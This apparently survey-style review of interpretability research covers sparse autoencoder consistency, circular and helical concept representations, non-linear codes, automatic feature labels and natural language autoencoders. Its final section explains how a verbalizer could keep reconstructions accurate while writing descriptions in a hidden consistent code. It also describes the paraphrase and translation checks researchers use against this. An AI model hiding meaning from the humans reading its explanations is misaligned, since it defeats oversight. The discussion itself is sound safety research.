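If a dictionary listed a model's concepts, training the SAE again should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Standard SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

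This is a serious problem for unfamiliar concepts. If one run has an entry for French and the next doesn't, a researcher can use a probe to check whether the model represents French. If an entry with no obvious meaning appears only in the first run, she can't easily tell whether the second run missed a concept or the entry never matched one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the chance that each feature would reappear in another run, and found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

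They also used artificial data to show how an unstable feature can reflect something real. Suppose a concept occupies a plane. One run may describe it with a horizontal and a vertical arrow, and another may describe the same plane with two diagonal ones. This makes the dictionary as a whole more trustworthy, but it doesn't help much with interpreting one entry at a time.

Choi and colleagues tried to make the entries themselves more consistent. They suspected that the encoder caused the inconsistency, because it has to calculate all the strengths in a single step. In one artificial test, they kept a trained dictionary fixed and recalculated the strengths separately for each activation, which raised the correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for a few strengths that give a good reconstruction,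 then readjusts them without the penalty that makes them too small. It then updates the directions, while discouraging near-duplicate entries from being active together.

ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On two language models and two image models, the average similarity between matching entries from different runs was 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. ConSDL improved the agreement between runs about strengths by more, 13.3% over the best alternative. The method takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues have tried it only on fairly small models.

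In Choi and colleagues' artificial tests, dictionaries that agreed more closely across runs also tended to be closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.90. Consistency is therefore useful evidence for an unfamiliar concept, though they acknowledge it is not proof. Several runs can make the same mistake. In the dog example, every run could settle on the replacement direction and agree perfectly on a dictionary that differs from the model's own.

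### SAEs against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether sparse autoencoder dictionaries improve probes. If the entries of a dictionary correspond to concepts, a probe trained on those entries should do better than one trained on the raw activation when the labels are poor. The researchers compared the two kinds of probe with very few examples, with one label much rarer than the other, with some labels wrong, and with test data that differed from the training data.

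Probes built on SAEs outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data, but simpler methods produced similar results.

This is good evidence against using an SAE to detect a concept that already has labels. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar concepts, because every task in the study had labels from the start. Peng and colleagues' distinction between concepts as inputs and as outputs suggests one defence of SAEs, that they can propose concepts nobody would have thought to probe for. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks. Still, SAEs did not succeed when labels were scarce. If they had, that would have been a reason to trust the dictionary's entries in cases that no one can check.

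### The unexplained remainder

Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE explained about 85% of the variance in Gemma's activations, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the model's concepts the dictionary contains. In their artificial test, most SAEs explained 71% of the variance but missed more than 90% of the directions.

The remainder could include noise, concepts too rare to get their own entry, and concepts that don't take the form of a single direction. Choi and colleagues found more consistent entries as they enlarged their dictionaries, so a larger dictionary may recover part of the remainder. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah's less optimistic suggestion that much of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

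Researchers can measure how much the remainder matters by replacing an activation with its reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model's predictions become. Heap and colleagues compare this drop in performance with the drop from replacing the activation with zeros. A small drop means that the model's predictions mostly don't depend on the remainder for the test text. The remainder could still contain a concept that matters on only a few inputs, because the drop is averaged over all of them. Reading the dictionary won't reveal such a concept either if it has no entry there.

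### Are the neurons already legible?

All this work on dictionaries starts from the belief that individual neurons are the wrong unit to study. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that neurons mostly have understandable functions, and that researchers can study them directly without first training a dictionary. Cammarata helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, and now thinks he and others misread it.

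One famous neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed arbitrary. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now says the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to pointed flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activity. He attributes many other odd neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related cases. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

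He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also re-examined GPT-2 XL, in which his team could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in 2023. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

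Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. The Qwen3 audit is preliminary, and a technical companion paper has yet to appear. He adds that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single thing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The models differ, and even for GPT-2 XL the tools and the standard of interpretation have changed.

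Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but doubted that it changes the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look like mixtures of meanings. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that explaining part of what each neuron does won't guarantee a complete account, because neurons may do something different in combination.

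Even if neurons were legible, some dictionaries would still be necessary. Many SAEs, including those of Karvonen, Heap and Korznikov and their colleagues, work on the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, rather than on the neurons inside a layer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says he expects the neurons inside layers to be fairly easy to study as they are, but thinks researchers will still need some way to decompose the running vector.

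If Cammarata is right, though, studying neurons has advantages for finding unfamiliar concepts. A model's neurons don't change when a researcher repeats the analysis, and studying them doesn't rely on a reconstruction that leaves out some of their activity. He also gives examples of concepts that people can describe but have no word for. One neuron tracks the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. The V-shape neuron suggests that some units look incoherent only because researchers try to describe them with nouns.

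Someone who looks hard enough can find a common theme in almost any collection, but some of Cammarata's examples are harder to explain that way. One neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found words with "pr" in both. Researchers could test the claim more generally by applying the same audit to random combinations of neurons. If those also seemed to have one main meaning 90% of the time, the estimate would reflect the readers' skill at finding themes more than the neurons themselves.

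## Concepts that are not single directions

Neurons and dictionary features each give one number per input, but some concepts take several numbers to describe. The best-understood example comes from a small network that learned arithmetic, because researchers have worked out almost every step of its method.

### Adding by rotation

In modular addition, sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number, so 4 + 11 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized these pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it added new pairs almost perfectly.

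A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was too large. The network instead turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give a point on a circle, and combines two numbers with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees, so 4 becomes 120 degrees and 11 becomes 330 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.5 and 0.87 for 4, and 0.87 and −0.5 for 11. The identities give

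cos(w(4 + 11)) = (−0.5 × 0.87) − (0.87 × −0.5) = 0

sin(w(4 + 11)) = (0.87 × 0.87) + (−0.5 × −0.5) ≈ 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90 degrees, which is the angle for 3. The method works without checking whether the sum went past 12.

The network then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a fixed c, this is a weighted sum of two numbers the network has already computed, so computing it takes only one step. In the clock example, the score is 1 for 3, 0.87 for 4 and −1 for 9.

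With 113 possible answers, a single circle doesn't separate the correct answer clearly enough from the others. The network uses five circles, with w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle for k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and this wrong answer scores only 1.4.

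Nanda and colleagues found the network's method by noticing that its activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the vectors representing the 113 inputs. Only six frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each had more than 85% of their variance explained by a single frequency.

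They then tested the explanation by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Keeping only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, halved the loss, and removing just those ten made the network do worse than guessing. The network therefore relies on the rotations, and the rest of what it computes mostly makes its predictions worse.

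A researcher who expected the schoolbook method might have trained a probe for whether the sum exceeds 112. Even if the probe succeeded, it would detect a step that the rotation method doesn't need. Choosing the wrong mathematical description can also make a simple method look complicated. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes networks that learned modular multiplication. An ordinary Fourier transform found nearly all frequencies in them, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition. A version of the transform designed for multiplication found only a few.

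These networks turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. As with the relative labels in Othello, the representation looks simple once the researcher uses the right variables.

The task alone doesn't determine which variables a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different methods for the same additions.

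### Circles and curves in language models

Language models also use circular representations, although nobody trains them specifically on modular arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for representations that need more than one dimension. They call a representation reducible if its axes can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and dog breeds in the second. A circle doesn't split either way, since each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

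They searched with sparse autoencoders, grouping dictionary entries with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found circles for months and for years of the twentieth century as well as the one for days of the week. Of 1,000 groups ranked by how hard they were to split, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

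Engels and colleagues couldn't say why they found so few interpretable shapes. There may be few to find, the method may have missed shapes with more than two dimensions, or some of the other high-ranking groups may represent concepts the researchers didn't recognize. The circles they did recognize follow orders people already know, so we can't tell how many unfamiliar ones they overlooked.

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the activations for whole numbers in three language models with a generalized helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 27, 37 and 47 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10, but differ along the line and on the circle that repeats every 100.

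To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in an addition problem and replaced its activation with the helix's approximation for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Using the complete original activation raised it by 8.34, and using an approximation based on the directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on three other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably also represents numbers in ways the helix does not capture.

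*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end when it continues a document with lines of fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, a quantity that people rarely count. It estimates how many more characters will fit and compares that with the length of the next word.

A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Capturing 95% of the curve's variation took six dimensions. A linear probe can succeed on such a curve, just as height is enough to tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase, so its success doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction.

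The curve's turns help the model tell counts apart without using many dimensions. Nearby counts would be hard to distinguish on a straight line, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions, whereas the curve needs only six. Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count to align it with a similar curve for the line width, which lets the model detect when the line is nearly full. Changing the activation only within the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

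Ten dictionary features each cover part of this curve. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, and another at 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues needed these features to find the curve. They had first tried probes and interventions without looking at any features, and made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. But they also describe the many small features as a "complexity tax", because one curve is easier to understand than ten features and all their interactions. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar features in openly available models, and says that automatic descriptions of them often missed their role in counting.

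### Does the model compute with the circle?

Finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't establish that the model calculates by moving around it. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed only the activation's position on the circle, setting the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one for a different starting day. The circle therefore contains the information about the starting day that the model uses. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B.

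Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition for these questions. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they transferred part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually produced February. When they transferred part of the activation from the August question into an addition problem, the model produced 14, or sometimes 114.

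The same 28 neurons help with this addition for numbers, hours, weekdays and months. They use circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, much like those in the helix, rather than every 12 months. The circle of months for the answer appears only several layers later. So a researcher who found the circle of months and assumed that the model rotates around it, as the small network does, would be wrong. The intermediate result is the number 14, which is a familiar concept but not an obvious label to probe for in a question about months.

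Points on the circle between neighbouring days also seem to be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifts it slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curves match differences in the model's output, so moving an activation along the curve should change the output smoothly.

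Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute the claim that days of the week form a ring. They moved activations around the circle in Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps. Near the output, the predictions changed smoothly. In an early layer, however, they hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states.

They also checked whether the model represents anything between the days. Clock times shifted activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by more than an hour.

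Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations between neighbouring days on the circle either. If a sentence said that a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of towards the other day. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike.

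These results make it unlikely that the model uses the weekday circle as a continuous scale. They may not extend to character counts or colours, because days are already separate values. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model's scores for weekday names account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

### Seven days in two dictionaries

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. A sparse autoencoder might learn a dictionary of seven features, each pointing at one day, or of four features, pointing right, left, up and down. The second dictionary needs two features per axis because feature strengths can't be negative.

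| Day | Activation | Seven features | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | Monday 1 | Right 1 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | Tuesday 1 | Right 0.62, up 0.78 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | Wednesday 1 | Left 0.22, up 0.97 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | Thursday 1 | Left 0.90, up 0.43 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | Friday 1 | Left 0.90, down 0.43 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | Saturday 1 | Left 0.22, down 0.97 |
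| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | Sunday 1 | Right 0.62, down 0.78 |

The seven-feature and four-feature dictionaries both rebuild all seven activations exactly. But the standard SAE's penalty on feature strengths is λ for every day with the seven-feature dictionary and averages 1.27λ with the four-feature one. Training therefore favors the seven features if the dictionary has room for them. A TopK SAE with only one active entry available for the day would also need all seven to rebuild the activations exactly.

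The seven features are easy to name, but their strengths don't reveal the order of the days. Monday's strengths are a 1 followed by six zeros, and each other day has the 1 in a different place, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The order appears only in the features' directions, whose cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. Comparing the directions can therefore recover the circle, as Engels and colleagues did by grouping similar features.

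The four features preserve the order but are awkward to name. "Right" is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and "left" from Wednesday to Saturday.

Which dictionary is better depends on whether the model uses the points on the circle between the days. If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven features may describe the weekdays quite well, and the four features would wrongly imply that every point on the circle means something. If the concept really is continuous, the four features can rebuild any point exactly. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, a single feature from the seven leaves an error of at least 19% of the activation's squared length, so that dictionary would need more and more features to follow the circle closely.

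A person who sees seven features named after days can put them in order without studying their directions, because they already know the order of the days. They have no such knowledge to rely on when the concept is unfamiliar, as with the fragments of "golden retriever".

### Each encoder favours certain shapes

An SAE can use a direction only if its encoder can detect when the corresponding entry should be active. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every encoder therefore has built-in assumptions about the shape of concepts, even though it is trained without labels.

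In a standard or JumpReLU SAE, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. This suits a concept only if such a boundary separates it from other concepts. In a TopK SAE, only the k entries with the largest values are active, so which ones are active depends mostly on the activation's direction. This suits concepts that differ in direction and need the same number of dimensions.

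Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A standard SAE can have an entry active above 1.5, which detects the concepts at 2 and 3, or one active below 2.5, which detects those at 1 and 2, but no single cut-off detects only the concept at 2. In a TopK encoder without added constants, scaling an activation multiplies every entry's score by the same factor, so the encoder selects the same entries at all three distances.

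A TopK SAE also activates the same number of entries, k, for every input, although a concept like truth might need one dimension and a day of the week two. A k that suits one kind of concept may therefore be too small or too large for another. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of active entries, so they handle this difference better.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on simple artificial data, on model activations in partly artificial settings, and on large natural datasets. SAEs failed to recover concepts that violated their encoders' assumptions. The researchers then designed an encoder called SpaDE, which allows for concepts that no flat boundary separates and concepts that differ in their number of dimensions. It found concepts that the other SAEs missed.

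This complicates the search for unfamiliar concepts, because a researcher can't choose an encoder to suit a concept whose shape she doesn't know. She can train several types of SAE and compare the results, but disagreement between types is as hard to interpret as disagreement between runs.

### How real dictionaries divide up a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent a concept manifold. In shattering, each feature covers its own small part of the manifold, like the seven features for days of the week. In compact capture, a small group of features covers the whole shape and works like a set of axes, as the four features do. In dilution, many features cover overlapping parts, and no small group is enough to rebuild the whole shape.

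To see when each occurs, they trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. SAEs with very few active entries shattered the shapes. Small groups of entries captured the shapes best when about four entries were active, and SAEs with many more active entries diluted them. The number of active entries and the size of the dictionary therefore both affect how a concept appears.

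They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance in its activations. None captured the shapes compactly. A shape's reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions it needed, which is a sign of dilution. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a temperature curve, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end and a feature for extreme heat covers the other. Both labels may be accurate without revealing that the model has a temperature scale.

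If a good dictionary already contains a shape in pieces, researchers may be able to put it back together. Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active instead of by direction. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The number Jᵢⱼ measures the link between features i and j after accounting for the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

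Features that act as axes for a shape tend to be active together, whereas features for separate parts of it exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features with strong positive or negative links. Comparing the features' directions can miss these groups, because features at opposite ends of a curve may point in very different directions.

The researchers tested five ways of measuring how features are related, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of how often features are active together separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. When the researchers applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary without labels, they found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise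 a scientific measurement is.

Finding this last group is promising because no one had to think of the concept first. However, nine features are a small test, and people could readily describe the new concept once they saw it. Features that rarely occur together may also not belong to one curve. For example, French and German text rarely occur together, but the model may not have a scale running from one to the other. Researchers still have to examine the shape of each group and test whether the model uses it. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call regrouping a workaround, since features that respond to several things make the links between features less clear.

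### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Circles and helices are curved, but a few directions still span the space that contains them. Some representations can't be isolated even in a space like this. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes networks that read a sequence one token at a time, store it in a single activation, and then repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 neurons, distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction, which the paper compares to the layers of an onion.

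In a made-up version for sequences of two letters, A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the vector for a sequence is the first letter's vector plus one tenth of the second's.

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

The larger number identifies the first letter. Subtracting that letter at full size leaves a small remainder, which identifies the second. For AB, subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.1), so the second letter is B.

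A linear probe can read the first letter by checking whether the first number is above 0.5, but it can't read the second letter. The two numbers always add up to 1.1, so all four activations lie on a straight line. As the first number rises from 0 to 1.1, the second letter alternates B, A, B, A, so no single cut-off can separate A from B.

An SAE could give each complete sequence its own entry, but with ten possible letters and five positions it would need 100,000 entries, and none of them would represent "the second letter is B" on its own. Someone who knows to peel off one layer at a time can decode the letters easily, but the usual tools may not isolate them at all.

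Networks with 128 or more neurons stored the token at each position in its own linear subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, though according to the paper they were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. Magnitude codes may therefore be most likely when a network has few dimensions to spare. The evidence comes from small recurrent networks on an artificial task, so it counts against the strong version of the hypothesis but does not show that onion codes are common in large language models.

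### When any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows why researchers can't solve this problem by letting their methods look for representations of any shape. It examines causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They then take the value of one variable from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

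Feucht and colleagues used a version of this test with linear maps, in which each variable has to occupy a few directions. The paper proves that if the map can take any form, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under mild conditions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations. The map can then, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself by identifying the input from the activation, computing whatever variable the algorithm needs, and translating the changed variable back into an activation that gives the required output.

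In practice, flexible maps also reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on networks with random weights. The tasks included deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The paper acknowledges that its proof can be seen as a form of overfitting, but the learned maps also worked on new inputs, so testing on new data, the usual protection against overfitting, did not rule them out.

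As with the Othello colour probe, researchers must choose which maps to allow. The choice matters more here because even a successful intervention may reveal little about the network's own method. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss an onion code, while those who allow any map can find an algorithm the network doesn't implement. The paper recommends using linear maps where there is reason to think the concept is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

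Shapes such as circles and helices are a reasonable compromise because they go beyond single directions but have few enough parameters that a fit can fail. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix stopped working when they fitted it to numbers in random order, whereas an unrestricted map could have matched the shuffled numbers as well as the ordered ones. For an unfamiliar concept, nobody knows in advance which simple shape to try, so a failed fit may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong one.

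## Putting recovered features into words

After isolating a direction or a curve, a researcher still has to find out what it represents. Some dictionaries have more than 100,000 features, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. Newer methods skip the dictionary and train a language model to turn whole activations into text. Both kinds of description are easy to trust because they are easy to read, but they can be wrong or incomplete and still score well on the usual tests.

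### Automatic labels and their scores

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes the standard procedure for putting a feature into words. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model they are studying and gather passages that activate a feature. They give these passages to a second language model, which summarizes what they have in common. To score the summary, they have a language model use it to predict the feature's activity on new passages.

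In the original version of this test, called simulation, the language model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature. This takes a lot of computation, so later tests are simpler. In detection, the model predicts whether a passage activates the feature at all, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether a highlighted token does. Across 105 features, detection and fuzzing scores correlated at only 0.64, so a label can score well on one test and only moderately on the other.

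Suppose that a feature is active on French prose and on Latin legal phrases, but not on French recipes. The passages that activate it most strongly are all French prose, so the language model labels it "French text". The researchers then test this label on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random passages that don't:

| Kind of passage | Passages in the test | Feature active? | Prediction from the label |
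|---|---|---|---|
| French prose | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Latin legal phrases | 10 | Yes | No |
| Other text | 100 | No | No |
| French recipes | 0 | No | Yes |

The label correctly predicts 190 of the 200 passages, a score of 95%, although it leaves out the Latin. If the researchers had tested it only on passages that activate the feature strongly, it would have scored 100%. The recipes are too rare to affect the score. If one in 10,000 of the passages that don't activate the feature is a French recipe, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one.

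A researcher who knows French can think of other kinds of French text on which to test a feature labeled "French". If a feature represents an unfamiliar concept, she will probably label it with the nearest familiar category, and she won't know which exceptions to look for.

A stricter test is to replace each feature's real activity with the activity predicted from its label, then run the model. If the labels were complete, the model should perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work and got mostly negative results.

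### Recognizing a feature without describing it

Paulo and Belrose question whether a feature needs a short description. They count it as interpretable if a person can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't. In their test, a person sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the intruder, which doesn't. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

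They took the test themselves on 105 features from a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other four passages activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83 and were mostly lower, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

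In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so much more strongly or weakly than the rest. When the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weakest passage 51% of the time, though strength shouldn't matter if each feature stood for a single yes-or-no concept. It did no better than chance at finding a strong passage among weak ones, perhaps because the weak ones had too little in common. A label based on the strongest passages may therefore not fit the weaker ones.

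This definition suits unfamiliar concepts better than automatic labelling, since people can often recognize a pattern before they have a word for it. But the intruder is usually about something unrelated, so someone who thinks the feature in the table means "French text" would do well without noticing the exception for recipes. The test also can't identify concepts that people don't perceive, such as the faint image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

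### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation instead of one feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA learns to rebuild activations without labels, but its intermediate step is text rather than a list of feature strengths.

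An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and computes a vector from it. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's explanation, and R(z) is the reconstructor's vector. The reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the text. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more likely if they lead to smaller errors.

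A language model doesn't normally receive activations from its middle layers as input, so an unmodified copy used as the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This first stage explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and joint training raised that to 60 to 80%.

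In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's explanation at the line break already contained the word "rabbit", which the model then used to end the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model uses to choose its rhyme.

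### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be true. Suppose that an NLA writes "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs, and rebuilds both activations perfectly. If the verbalizer swapped the two words and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions would be just as good. In general, let π be any reversible rule for replacing one text with another. If the verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor reverses the rule before computing its vector, the result is

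R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z)

The error is the same for a correct description and a consistent code, so the objective can't distinguish them. The contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss has a similar weakness, since a probe can minimize it without tracking whether statements are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the explanations stay readable because training starts with summaries and a penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing can change. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

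To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the NLA didn't depend much on exact wording. But these checks can't detect a code based on meaning. If the verbalizer wrote "dog" for cats, a French translation would contain "chien", and the reconstructor could still recover the concept of a cat. A reader would notice the mistake if the passage was about cats, but might miss a similar mistake about a concept that never appeared in the passage.

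A complete swap is unlikely after training on sensible summaries, but NLA explanations often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that wasn't in the passage. This false detail can still help with reconstruction because it indicates that the topic is Korean dynastic history.

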